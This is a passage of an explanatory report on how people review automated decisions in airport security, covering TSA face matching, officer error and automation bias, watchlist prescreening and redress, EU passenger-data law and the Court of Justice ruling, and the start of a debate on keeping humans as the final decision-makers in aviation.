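At a checkpoint, a false non-match delays an honest traveller, so a threefold difference means one group is delayed more often. The differences are larger in how often programs accept impostors. If a single threshold accepts one random impostor in 100,000 in one group and one in 1,000 in another, a stolen passport is much easier to use in the second group. An agency could detect such a difference only by testing its own program at its own threshold, because the 189 programs varied so widely.

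### One photograph or a gallery

TSA uses face matching in two ways. One is one-to-one matching, in which software compares a live face with a single claimed identity. The agency's standard machine, the second-generation Credential Authentication Technology (CAT-2), compares the traveller's face with the photograph on their document. It also authenticates the document and retrieves the traveller's flight and prescreening details. TSA had more than 2,100 of these machines at over 250 airports in April 2025, according to Biometric Update's *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID*. TSA's latest budget request would allow the programme to be completed in 2029 instead of 2042.

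In one-to-many matching, the software compares a face with a gallery of many people. TSA PreCheck Touchless ID uses this method. Members of TSA's trusted-traveller programme who have opted in through an airline can use the service without showing a document. According to TSA's page about the service, CBP's Traveler Verification Service turns the live image into a template and searches for a match among templates of passport and visa photographs that CBP has loaded in advance. Touchless ID was available at 28 airports in January 2026, and TSA planned to reach 65 that spring, according to The Spokesman-Review's *TSA's faster PreCheck lane is expanding to more airports*.

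A gallery gives chance more opportunities. If f is the false match rate for one comparison and the gallery holds N other people, the probability of at least one false match is roughly

1 − (1 − f)^N

At the middle threshold in the table, f is 1 in 100,000, so an impostor holding one stolen passport has a 0.001% chance of matching it. Against a gallery of 5,000 people, the impostor's chance of matching somebody is nearly 5%. To reduce that chance, the operator can keep the gallery small or raise the threshold, but a higher threshold sends more honest travellers to an officer.

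Face recognition can work well when it searches a small gallery of stored photographs. In *Identification for Paperless Travel and Immigration* (2021), NIST simulated boarding for flights of 420 passengers. At least seven programs recognised 99.5% or more of the passengers from a single stored photograph each, which would leave about two people per flight for staff to check by hand.

The two methods also leave the officer with different evidence. At a CAT-2 machine, the officer has a document, a live person and the result of comparing them, while in a Touchless ID lane the officer has only the person and a result. A TSA spokesman told The Spokesman-Review that travellers there show only their face before the officer "just waves them right into the checkpoint". An officer who doubted a match would have to ask for a document, which the service is meant to make unnecessary.

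### What happens after a failed match

Suppose a traveller's passport photograph is nine years old, and she has since lost weight and started wearing glasses. Her match score falls just below the threshold. The officer asks her to take off the glasses, look straight at the camera and try again. A retry often fixes poor lighting or a turned head, but she may well fail again because the photograph is so old.

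The officer then compares her with the photograph by eye and may ask for a second document. TSA officers resolve any matching problems, according to Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025), so a failed match does not by itself keep anyone off a flight. If the officer is satisfied, he lets her through. Otherwise the supervisor takes over and can look again, ask questions, have her identity checked against other records, or call the police if the passport may be borrowed. TSA can refuse entry to someone whose identity it cannot confirm.

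When a face match fails in a Touchless ID lane, the first step is the document check that other passengers go through. CBP has used fingerprints as a stronger second check at departure gates. In an early version of its exit programme, officers took them when they got no facial match, according to *Traveler Verification Service*, DHS's privacy assessment of the system. A fingerprint check does not depend on anyone's ability to compare faces, but it helps only if the government already holds the person's prints, which it often doesn't for passengers at a domestic checkpoint.

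Most people who fail the match are honest. If 10 of the 100,000 travellers were impostors, the software at the middle threshold would reject about 1,000 honest travellers. It would also reject all 10 impostors if none of them was a lookalike. An officer would therefore meet one impostor in about every 101 failed matches.

### How well officers compare faces

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested Australian passport officers. Each officer decided whether a photograph on a screen showed the person standing in front of them. They accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else and rejected 6% of the genuine ones. In a further test, the officers did no better than students. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to how long they had worked or trained. White and colleagues concluded that agencies would gain more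 by selecting people who are naturally good at the task.

If TSA officers made the same errors with the 1,010 travellers whom the software rejected, they would admit one or two of the 10 impostors and send the rest to the supervisor, along with about 60 honest travellers. The human check would still be useful, because it would spare about 940 honest travellers further questions and stop most impostors. This estimate is probably too favourable, because many faces that are hard for software to match are also hard for people.

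People miss more mismatched faces when mismatches are rare, as they do with weapons in X-ray images. In *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, Papesh and Goldinger (2014) showed volunteers pairs of photographs taken on average a year and a half apart. The volunteers missed more mismatches when 10% of the pairs were mismatched than when half were, and impostors at an airport must be far rarer than 10%. Letting the volunteers correct an answer, state their confidence or take a second look did not remove the effect.

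The officer also usually knows what the software decided. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some first saw a label stating that a computer or another person had judged the faces to be the same or different. The labels moved the ratings by a full step on the scale. Labels from a computer and from a person had the same effect, although the volunteers said they trusted people less at this task.

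The volunteers could tell matching from non-matching pairs equally well with and without labels, so they were still examining the faces. The labels changed how much resemblance they required before calling two faces the same. An officer influenced in this way will be more suspicious of an honest traveller after a failed match and more lenient towards an impostor after a false match. Telling officers to pay closer attention would not help much, because inattention was not the cause. They would do better to form a judgement before the result appears, although this adds a few seconds per traveller and TSA is trying to save time.

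Independent judgement can add a good deal to accuracy. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, found that combining one trained examiner's ratings with those of the best program was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings. The examiners worked without seeing the program's ratings and had months to finish, whereas a checkpoint officer has to decide while passengers queue.

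### Gates that open by themselves

When the first electronic gates opened in Atlanta in August 2025, TSA (2025) said they compared a traveller's face, document and boarding pass "without the need for a human operator". CLEAR, a private company that sells faster passage through security, runs the gates, while TSA remains responsible for identification and vetting.

TSA has since tested its own gates. Cudahy (2026), in *TSA trials new security 'e-gates' at major East Coast airport*, described the start of a trial at Charlotte, where PreCheck members insert a document. ABC News' *New self-service TSA ID checks at some airports could help save time* (2026) reported that Charlotte had eight lanes and that TSA moved officers from the identity desks to other parts of the checkpoint. The gates that opened at Newark around Labor Day use a gallery instead. The Points Guy's *TSA brings new 'e-gates'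 to Newark* reported that eligible United passengers step into a booth, a camera photographs them, and the gate typically opens within seconds. TSA puts the average saving at about three seconds per passenger, so the larger benefit is probably staffing.

Suppose one officer watches eight gates and each admits a traveller every 10 seconds. The officer then has 48 faces to check each minute, or 1.25 seconds for each, which is too little time for a careful comparison even with the photographs to hand. At a 1% failure rate, a traveller fails the match about every two minutes. If the officer needs two minutes to examine a document and question its holder, failed matches take up almost the whole shift and leave little time to watch the gates. The travellers waiting to be examined would also pressure the officer to let the next one through.

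The gates may remove less protection than this suggests, because an officer who sees a "match" on the screen and has met no impostor in years probably catches few lookalikes. Officers do catch other things, such as a person holding up a picture to the camera or two people trying to pass together, so the gates need sensors or staff to catch these.

Nobody outside the government can tell how many impostors either arrangement stops. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, found that TSA kept no count of the impostors it detected and had no estimate of those it missed, according to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*. TSA could produce an estimate by sending testers through the gates with other people's documents, and by having an officer who has not seen the result recheck a random sample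 of matched travellers.

### The right to decline

Face matching at TSA checkpoints is voluntary. A traveller can ask for a standard ID check, and an officer then compares their face with the document by eye. Using the gates is optional too. Someone who has joined Touchless ID can decline on the day, though TSA acknowledges that the template of their passport photograph may already be in the gallery.

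Many travellers do not know about this right. The Algorithmic Justice League, an American group that campaigns against biased AI, collected accounts from hundreds of travellers over two years. Of these, 99% had received no spoken notice that they could decline and half did not report seeing a sign, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA's Facial Recognition Technology* (2025). Marketplace's *Travelers aren't big fans of TSA's facial recognition program, report finds* (2025) reported that 74% were unaware of the choice.

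These percentages do not describe travellers in general. *Comply to Fly?*, the Algorithmic Justice League's report, explains that people filled in scorecards in response to a campaign that also told them they could decline. People with a bad experience had more reason to take part. Still, 99% is hard to explain by selection alone, which suggests that officers rarely mention the choice. A sign beside a camera is also easy to miss while looking for a passport in a moving queue.

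The right to decline the software check weakens security. An impostor who expects the software to catch him can decline and be checked by an officer instead, who by White's figures would accept the wrong photograph 14% of the time. TSA could make the manual check more thorough for everyone who declines, but a ten-minute check would punish people for using their right. If TSA tested how well officers match faces and gave this job to the best of them, the manual check would improve without becoming slower.

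### What the inspector general found

In November 2024, a group of senators asked the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, to examine TSA's use of face recognition. DHS OIG (2025) replied in January that it had considered their concerns when planning its work. The unclassified summary of its subsequent audit, OIG-26-27, is dated 15 September 2026, and the detailed findings are classified.

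The public part concerns data protection. CAT-2 machines deleted passengers' information promptly in routine use, as TSA had always maintained. However, a contractor could copy images of driving licences and passports while repairing or upgrading the machines. TSA had no clear policy on this access, did not track when the contractor extracted data and could not verify that it had deleted the copies. TSA also did not tell the affected passengers that the contractor might have stored their information. The inspector general called this a "significant weakness".

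In *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Cope and Ladun (2026) see massive privacy implications for the millions who do not opt out. The summary supports their concern about weak controls, but it does not show that anyone misused the images or say how many passengers were affected. TSA accepted all three recommendations on data handling, though it and the inspector general had not yet agreed on how to carry out one of them.

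The classified part bears more directly on the officer's decision. Auditors took fraudulent identity documents to checkpoints to test whether the technology and staff detected them and how officers responded to the machines' results. These tests produced three findings and six recommendations, one of which TSA rejected, according to Biometric Update's *DHS audit exposes TSA access control failures amid biometric expansion*. There is good reason to keep the details secret, since they could help someone use a false passport. But the public also cannot learn how well the human check worked, while TSA is moving officers away from the identity desks. Publishing an overall detection rate, without the methods that evaded detection, might be a workable compromise.

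### American policy is unsettled

DHS adopted Directive 026-11, its policy on face recognition, in 2023. The directive calls for performance testing and for protections against discrimination and inappropriate surveillance. It lets American citizens decline face recognition in most uses outside law enforcement, and bars officials from taking enforcement action based solely on a facial identification. DHS later removed the directive from its public website. In May 2025, Kristi Noem, then the DHS secretary, told a Senate committee that it remained in place but was under review. In October 2026, Biometric Update still listed the review's outcome as an open question. The directive's protections are weaker than statutory ones because DHS can withdraw them without asking Congress.

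The oversight board's staff published their report on TSA in the same month as Noem's testimony. The board had lacked a quorum since President Trump removed three of its members in January 2025. Its staff called routine CAT-2 matching a "nearly ideal case of data protection", because the images normally stay on the machine for only a few seconds, but they also asked for access logs and audits. The later finding about the contractor shows why the logs mattered. The Record reported that the staff insisted participation remain optional. According to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, they also found that DHS had never done the privacy compliance review its own directive required.

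A bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill in May 2025 that would put some of these limits into law. It would let officers scan the faces only of travellers who opt in and use the scans only to verify identity, and it would require officers to delete the scans immediately afterwards. Senator Jeff Merkley, one of the sponsors, claims that TSA plans to bring the technology to 430 airports and eventually make it mandatory, but TSA still describes it as voluntary. The measure was still a bill in January 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review.

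Requiring travellers to opt in would change more than letting them opt out does. At present, a traveller who misses the sign has in effect agreed to the face scan. Under the bill, that traveller would go through the manual check, so TSA would need enough officers at the desks who are good at it.

### Two people under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats face-matching systems differently depending on their purpose. It lists remote biometric identification as a high-risk use, defining it as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a reference database. Biometric verification is an automated one-to-one comparison with data the person provided earlier. The Act exempts it from the high-risk list if the system's sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be.

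A document reader like CAT-2 would therefore fall outside the high-risk category for biometrics. A camera that searches everyone in a departure hall for wanted people would be high-risk, and the Act would prohibit police from running it in real time except for a few serious purposes. Touchless ID is harder to classify because it searches a gallery, which goes beyond verification, but travellers sign up and stand in front of the camera, so it is probably not "remote".

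In addition to the Act's general duties of human oversight, Article 14(5) bars anyone from acting on a remote identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the purposes for which a European airport is most likely to use remote identification.

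A second confirmation protects people from a false match only if it is independent of the first. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 14% of false matches, the rate at which White's passport officers accepted the wrong photograph. If the reviewers' errors were independent, both would confirm about 2%. But both see the same pair of faces, which the software selected because they look alike, and both know that it reported a match. If they always made the same mistakes, both would confirm the full 14%. An operator could get closer to 2% by hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second, and by mixing in pairs the software had rejected so that neither reviewer could assume a match.

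## How people flagged before the flight are reviewed

An officer at the checkpoint can often settle a failed face match by comparing the traveller with their passport. A flag from prescreening is harder to settle there, because it comes from software and analysts elsewhere, often days earlier, and the officer may see only an instruction to search the passenger more thoroughly. In the United States, an analyst examines each possible match with the list of people barred from flying, and a centre run by the FBI makes the final decision on whether the traveller is the person listed. This review only checks identity, so if the listing itself is a mistake, the traveller has to seek a correction through a separate process.

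### Watchlists, risk rules and random selection

Software can flag passengers because their details resemble a watchlist entry, their trip fits a risk rule, or they were selected at random.

The main American watchlist of named individuals is the terrorist watchlist, which the FBI-run Threat Screening Center maintains. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies nominate people, and the center accepts or rejects each nomination. Most entries require at least a reasonable suspicion that the person has been, is or intends to be involved in terrorism. Three parts of the list matter most to air passengers, according to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025).

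| Part of the watchlist | Who is on it | What happens when they fly |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | Suspects who also pose a specific threat, such as attacking an aircraft | They cannot board any flight to, from or over the United States |
| Selectee List | Suspects who meet further, secret criteria | They get extra screening, and an air marshal may join the flight |
| Expanded Selectee List | Other suspects | They may face the same measures as people on the Selectee List |

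A risk rule describes a kind of trip or traveller without naming anyone. A hypothetical rule might flag anyone who buys a one-way ticket in cash within a day of returning from a certain region. CBP applies rules to international passengers and sends TSA the records of those who score above a threshold, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation and Coordination of TSA's Secure Flight Program* (2012). Random selection requires no suspicion and makes it harder for an attacker to predict who will be searched.

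The possible errors depend on why a passenger was flagged. A watchlist match may point to the wrong person, or to someone who is on the list but should not be. A risk rule may correctly match the details of a trip even though the passenger is harmless, and checking a passport would not reveal that error. A random selection is not based on anything about the passenger, so a reviewer has nothing to correct. All three can lead to the same extra search, and the passenger usually does not learn which one caused it.

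### From the booking to the boarding pass

TSA's prescreening programme, Secure Flight, started in 2009. Before then, airlines did their own checks of passengers against the watchlists. At first the programme only matched names, but it later began giving each passenger a risk category, according to GAO's *Secure Flight* (2014). The inspector general's account of the individual steps dates from 2012, and TSA may have changed some of them since.

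Federal regulations in the eCFR require passengers to give their full name, date of birth and sex when they book. Passengers can also add a number that identifies them as a trusted traveller or as someone who has applied for redress. The airline sends this information to TSA about 72 hours before departure, or immediately if the passenger books later than that. The airline must not issue a boarding pass until TSA returns a result, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile.

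The software scores how closely a passenger's details match a list entry, up to 100% for identical details. It clears passengers who score below a threshold, usually within seconds. It also clears those who score above the threshold if their redress number is on a list of people TSA has already distinguished from someone on the watchlist.

If the passenger matches the Expanded Selectee List or CBP's risk list, or comes up in the random draw, the software tells the airline to mark the boarding pass for extra screening. No analyst has to look at the record first. If the passenger is a possible match with the No Fly List, the Selectee List or a health list of people barred from flying, the software withholds the boarding pass and sends the record to an analyst.

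| Step | Who performs it | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Software | Booking details and list entries |
| First review | Secure Flight analyst | The match result, the passenger's earlier matches, the lists and two government databases |
| Document check | Airline agent | The passenger, their identity document and the instruction from TSA |
| Telephone review | TSA call agent and analyst | Details the airline reads out, which may include a passport number and physical description |
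| Final identity decision | Threat Screening Center | The possible match that TSA forwards and the watchlist record |
| Extra screening | Screener | The passenger, the bags and the mark on the boarding pass |

Suppose a woman shares her name with someone on the No Fly List but was born ten years later. The analyst may be able to clear her before she leaves home. If not, the airline asks her to show government identification at the airport. An agent corrects any errors in the booking, such as a mistyped birth year, and sends the details again. The software checks them again almost immediately, and if it still withholds the boarding pass, the agent calls TSA.

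In 2011, most of these calls lasted two to eight minutes. The airline agent and the analyst have to combine what they know by telephone because only the agent can see the woman and only the analyst can see the watchlist record. If the analyst concludes that she is the person on the list, a TSA intelligence analyst contacts the Threat Screening Center for a final decision. She may then be cleared to fly, face extra screening or be refused a boarding pass.

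Changing flights can undo a passenger's earlier clearance. Airlines told the inspector general that some passengers who moved to an earlier flight had their boarding passes withheld again, and that the resulting calls could take 30 minutes or more. This happened more often in bad weather, when many people rebooked. Some airlines printed the boarding passes anyway so that passengers would not miss their flights, but their staff were overriding the system without knowing why it had flagged those passengers. The inspector general recommended that TSA eliminate unauthorised overrides, and TSA agreed.

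### How many records reach an analyst

In 2012, Secure Flight analysts reviewed an average of 39,279 records a week, when the programme was screening about 2 million passengers a day. That is roughly one review for every 356 passengers, although a passenger who changed a booking could be reviewed several times. The operations centre received 114 calls a day, or about one for every 49 records reviewed.

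This suggests that analysts resolved most possible matches without speaking to anyone at the airport. It does not give the exact share they rejected, because some calls were about technical problems and some passengers were cleared after an airline agent corrected a detail. It also does not show how often analysts cleared someone they should have stopped.

Before the programme started, TSA tested for misses by creating variations of names on the No Fly List and comparing how many its software and the airlines' systems caught. The same method could test analysts if TSA mixed invented records into their normal work.

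### The end of Quiet Skies

The TSA's Quiet Skies programme used risk rules to select travellers who were not necessarily on any watchlist. Some got extra screening, and air marshals watched some in flight. On 5 June 2025, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem announced that the TSA was ending the programme. According to the Washington Examiner (2025), she said it cost about $200 million a year and had never stopped a terrorist attack.

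The absence of a foiled attack is by itself weak evidence that a programme doesn't work. Attacks on aircraft are so rare that even a useful programme might go years without stopping one, and nobody can count the people it deterred. But a programme that follows travellers needs some other evidence that it works. In 2020, the department's inspector general found that TSA lacked the performance measures to provide that evidence.

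Noem also accused the Biden administration of using Quiet Skies against political opponents. Paul (2025), in *Examining the Weaponization of the Quiet Skies Program*, told a Senate hearing that Tulsi Gabbard, now director of national intelligence, had noticed more searches and agents with dogs while she was criticising that administration. The House Oversight Committee (2025) asked for more records and said that evidence from the department confirmed its concerns about political use. In *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics* (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2025), Representative Bennie Thompson called Noem's accusation a lie.

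Outsiders could not easily test either claim because the rules were secret. Gabbard's experience at the airport would have been much the same whether a risk rule selected her because of an unusual trip or an official selected her for political reasons. To determine which happened, an investigator would need the rule as it stood at the time, her travel data and a record of any manual changes by officials.

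The programme also treated at least one well-connected traveller differently. The Hill's *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program* reported that officials put Senator Jeanne Shaheen's husband on the list in 2023 and removed him after she spoke to the head of TSA. Her spokesperson said she had not known he was being monitored under the programme. The removal may have been correct, but most people can't get a correction this way.

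Noem said that TSA's "critical aviation and security vetting functions will be maintained", according to Townhall. Ending Quiet Skies therefore did not end risk-based screening in general. CBP already flagged international passengers through a separate scoring system, and the announcement did not rule out TSA's use of other rules.

### Individual review under EU law

The European Union has a clearer legal rule about who must examine an automated match. Its 2016 directive on passenger name records (PNR) requires airlines to send booking data, including itineraries, contact details and payment information, to a passenger information unit in each member state. The unit's software compares the data with police databases and preset risk criteria to find people who may be connected to terrorism or serious crime.

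Someone at the unit must individually review every positive match by "non-automated means", according to European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*. The unit may pass the person's details to the police or another competent authority only after this review. Under Article 7(6), the authority may not rely solely on the automated processing to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affects them.

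An American passenger who matches CBP's risk list can get extra screening before any analyst looks at the individual match. Under the European directive, a person must review a risk match before the unit can pass it on. The systems have different purposes, though. Secure Flight controls boarding passes, while a European unit mainly tells other authorities whom they might want to examine.

European reviewers discard most of the matches. According to the European Commission's 2020 review of the directive, automated processing flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019, and units passed on 0.11% after human review. Out of a million passengers, this means:

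flagged by software = 5,900

passed on after review = 1,100

discarded = 4,800

share discarded = 4,800 / 5,900 = 81%

In its 2022 ruling, the Court of Justice similarly found that at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false positives. Reviewers clearly do not approve every match the software produces, but these figures do not show how accurate their decisions are. They could have wrongly cleared real suspects among the 4,800, and some people whose details they passed to the police may have done nothing wrong.

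### The ruling in Ligue des droits humains

The case, C-817/19, began when a Belgian human-rights group, Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's passenger-data law. The Court of Justice of the EU upheld the directive on 21 June 2022 but restricted how governments could use it. Under the *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), for example, governments may not process the data of every flight within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable.

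The Court found that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification" by human reviewers (quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2023). Member states must therefore give reviewers clear and precise rules and make sure units apply them consistently. The units must document their reviews so that they and others can check the work later. If a reviewer and the software disagree, the reviewer's result takes precedence.

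The risk criteria must also include circumstances that count in a traveller's favour. Suppose a rule flags people who book late and carry no luggage on a route that drug couriers often use. A sensible version might also include whether a passenger has made the same day trip every week for five years. Fewer harmless travellers would then need to be reviewed.

The Court barred units from applying these criteria with self-learning systems that can change the criteria, their weights or the assessment process without human intervention or review. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* quotes the Court's first reason, that the directive's requirement for "pre-determined" criteria rules out such systems. The paper also discusses the second, that the opacity of AI can make it impossible to know why a program flagged someone, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy in court.

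It is less clear whether the ruling also bars a model that learned from past data but stays fixed in use. The ban describes systems that keep changing themselves, so a fixed model could arguably comply. But a fixed neural network can be just as hard to explain as one still learning, so the Court's concern about opacity applies to both. A government using a fixed model would at least have to show that its reviewers could identify the reasons for a match.

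Those reasons matter to the reviewer as well as to a court. A reviewer can check whether someone booked late and paid in cash. A reviewer who sees only a score of 87 out of 100 has to guess what looked suspicious, and may rely on the traveller's name or nationality. The review would still be individual and non-automated, but it could introduce the discrimination that the Court wanted it to prevent.

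The ban is also narrower than it may sound because the Court's summary, reproduced by IEU Monitoring, applies it to assessment against risk criteria. The summary deals separately with comparison against databases, which must be non-discriminatory and list people or objects that authorities are seeking or have under alert.

### Applying for redress

In the United States, someone who has had trouble while travelling can apply to the DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP), which TSA administers. If the problem involves the watchlist, the Threat Screening Center reviews the case with the agencies concerned. Travellers can also use the programme for customs problems and extra searches unrelated to the watchlist.

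GAO counted about 20,000 inquiries from US citizens, nationals and permanent residents between 7 December 2021 and 30 September 2023. Only 289 came from people who were on the terrorist watchlist or whom officials had mistaken for someone on it.

| Outcome | Inquiries | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|
| No change to watchlist status | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
| Had never been on it, but misidentified | 21 | 7% |
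| Moved to a less restrictive part | 9 | 3% |

Excluding the 21 people who were never on the list, 97 of the remaining 268 (36%) were removed from the list or given a better status. That is a high rate for a list that can stop people boarding a plane. It shows that redress sometimes works, but it also suggests that the government's regular reviews had left many people listed longer than necessary.

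The 36% figure is not an error rate for all listings. People who think they can show a mistake are probably more likely to apply, and the center may remove someone because circumstances have changed, for example if the person no longer has ties to a suspect, even if the original listing was justified. GAO omitted the number of US persons on the list from its public report because agencies considered it sensitive.

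The ordinary process ends with a letter to the applicant. The letter may say that officials have made any necessary changes to the applicant's records, without saying whether the applicant was on the watchlist. It may also contain a redress number for future bookings. The inspector general explains that everyone who applies gets a number, but the number clears a passenger automatically only if it is also on the Cleared List. Giving everyone a number prevents people from using it to work out whether they are on the watchlist.

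US persons who cannot board because they are on the No Fly List can request further information. The government may confirm their status and, where possible, give reasons, and they can submit evidence in reply. The TSA administrator can then keep them on the list, remove or downgrade them, or send the case back to the Threat Screening Center. Nine people requested further information during the period GAO examined. By the end of that period, one had been downgraded and eight cases were still open. One person requested a final administrative appeal, which did not lead to removal from the list.

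These numbers are too small to give a reliable success rate, but the open cases suggest delays. GAO recommended that agencies set overall time limits for redress and track whether they meet their own deadlines. It also recommended that the National Counterterrorism Center review its nominations of US persons every year. By August 2025, agencies had fully carried out only one of GAO's 24 recommendations.

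### When a person makes the mistake

Rahinah Ibrahim's case shows why checking a traveller's identity is not enough. Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, arrived at San Francisco airport in January 2005 and learned that she was on the No Fly List. Police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. She was allowed to fly to Malaysia the next day, but the US government revoked her student visa, and she could not return to finish her degree in person.

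An FBI agent put Ibrahim on the No Fly List by mistake in November 2004. The form asked him to mark the databases in which she should *not* appear, but he misread the instructions and filled it in the opposite way. He discovered the mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in September 2013, almost nine years later.

Airlines still did the matching in 2005, but a Secure Flight analyst would probably not have corrected this error. Ibrahim was the person on the list, so comparing her name, birth date and passport would have confirmed the match. Her application for redress did not reveal the mistake either. TSA took about a year to answer, and its letter did not tell her whether she had been on the list.

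In January 2014, Judge William Alsup ruled for the plaintiff in *Ibrahim v. DHS* and ordered the government to correct its records. He compared the way a mistaken entry spreads between government databases to a bad credit report that never goes away. A reviewer who finds the same entry in five databases may count it as five pieces of evidence, although all five could have copied one wrongly completed form. To catch this, the reviewer would have to trace the entry to its source and ask the person who made it.

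*FBI v. Fikre* (2024) concerned the government's unexplained removal of Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, from the No Fly List. Fikre said that FBI agents told him in Sudan that he was on the list and offered to help remove him if he became an informant. He refused. He also said that authorities in the United Arab Emirates later imprisoned and tortured him at the FBI's request. The courts have not established whether these allegations are true.

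Fikre sued in 2013. The government took him off the No Fly List in 2016, gave no reason, and argued that he no longer had a case. An official stated that Fikre would not go back on the list based on the information then available. In March 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the lawsuit could continue because this statement did not show that the government would not list him again for the same conduct.

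The ruling did not decide whether Fikre should ever have been on the list. The government may have removed him because it had found a mistake, received new information, or wanted to avoid defending the listing in court. The 88 removals GAO counted are similarly hard to interpret. A correction helps the traveller at once, but unless officials explain it, neither the traveller nor the public can tell whether they have fixed the cause.

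Filing a lawsuit can also speed up a review. When the Threat Screening Center learns that someone who has already sought redress over the watchlist has sued, it gives the relevant agencies ten days to send any information that might affect the person's status. Reviews for ordinary applicants had no comparable overall deadline when GAO examined the system. People who can afford a lawyer may therefore get a faster answer, even if their case never reaches trial.

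### The case for secrecy

The government normally neither confirms nor denies that someone is on the watchlist. According to government documents GAO reviewed, disclosure could reveal how investigators obtained their information and lead suspects to change their behaviour, avoid detection or destroy evidence. If a terrorist group could check its members' status, it could send those who aren't on the list to an airport.

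This argument for secrecy is serious, but it is stronger for some facts than for others. A person whom airlines repeatedly refuse to board already has good reason to suspect a No Fly listing. People on the Selectee List who fly often can also find clues to their status. If TSA selected, hypothetically, 5% of passengers at random, a traveller would be selected on five flights in a row only about once in 3.2 million times. Someone searched on every trip could therefore rule out chance, though not a risk rule or confusion with another person. The reasons for a listing are much harder to work out, and disclosing them may expose an informant, so the government has a stronger case for keeping them secret.

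American courts have similarly distinguished between bans on flying and extra screening. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon found that the redress process then in place gave people on the No Fly List no meaningful way to contest their status. The government responded with a procedure that can confirm a listing and summarise the reasons. An appeals court upheld the revised procedure in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), even though it lets the government withhold evidence for national security. In *Elhady v. Kable* (2021), another appeals court rejected a challenge to the wider watchlist, finding that delays and extra searches at airports and borders did not restrict travel enough to require more process.

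The Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), a civil-rights group, asked Congress to go further than these courts have and guarantee notice, access to evidence and an independent way to challenge any listing (CAIR, 2025). With full notice, real suspects would learn that the government was watching them. Independent review is easier to reconcile with secrecy, because a judge or a lawyer with security clearance could examine the evidence without giving it to the traveller.

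The European Court took roughly this approach in Ligue des droits humains. During the administrative process, authorities need not show a traveller the exact risk criteria, but they must explain enough for the traveller to decide whether to go to court. If the case goes to court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program applied them. The traveller must also be able to examine this material, unless that would threaten state security.

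Such a review could have helped Ibrahim much earlier. A judge who saw the form and questioned the agent in private could have found the mistake without revealing an intelligence source.

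## Whether the final decision should always be a person's

A judge who finds a wrongly completed watchlist form and a controller who rejects an unsafe climb both do what people hope for when they say that a human should always make the final decision. The argument for that rule has four premises:

- People handle unforeseen cases better than machines.
- The person in post can use that judgement when it matters.
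- Accountability needs a person who made the decision.
- The public accepts these systems only on that condition.

The two claims about judgement depend on each other, because good judgement doesn't help if the person has no chance to use it. Accountability and public acceptance are separate reasons to have a person decide, and could justify doing so even where it made the work slightly less accurate. The word "always" is the hardest part to defend, since a premise that holds for controllers may not hold for screeners.

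### The pilots' bodies and the Transportation Secretary

Pilots' organisations defend the rule most firmly. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a December 2025 paper by the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, states that "a human should always be the final authority in decision-making". It says an AI system should offer a pilot options instead of a single answer, explain how it chose them and show how confident it is. It also says controllers should be able to audit, adjust and challenge what their tools produce.

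The two bodies argue that people use experience and intuition in situations nobody planned for, whereas software may stop responding at its design limits or produce a made-up solution without warning the user. They also argue that anyone responsible for an outcome needs a matching degree of control over it. If pilots shared decisions with software, some might act to protect themselves from liability instead of choosing the safest course.

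In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, ECA calls for people to remain the "sole decision-making authority" and warns against giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical work "at the current level of technological maturity". That qualification ties the position to today's software, so better software could overturn it. A rule that the final decision should always be a person's would apply however good the software became.

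ECA's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority* calls the pilot the "safety conscience" of air transport. In a statement opposing plans to replace some flight-deck pilots with automation, IFALPA described front-line operators such as pilots as "the most reliable failsafe components in the system". The dispute over those plans is about jobs as well as safety, but pilots also have more to lose from an unsafe landing than any software supplier does.

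Transportation Secretary Duffy's position is narrower than his "hell no" suggests. He told CBS News that AI is "a tool" and that "we do not replace humans in how we manage the airspace", but also that controllers make mistakes, which is why he wants to give them more tools. This rules out replacing controllers with AI, but it doesn't settle whether the controller or the tool should prevail when they conflict.

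### Two emergencies in 2009

In January 2009, geese disabled both engines of an airliner that had just left LaGuardia. The controller offered runways, but the captain judged that he could not reach any of them and landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. The crew's checklist for losing both engines was written for a much greater height, so the landing is about as good an example as aviation has of judgement in an unforeseen case.

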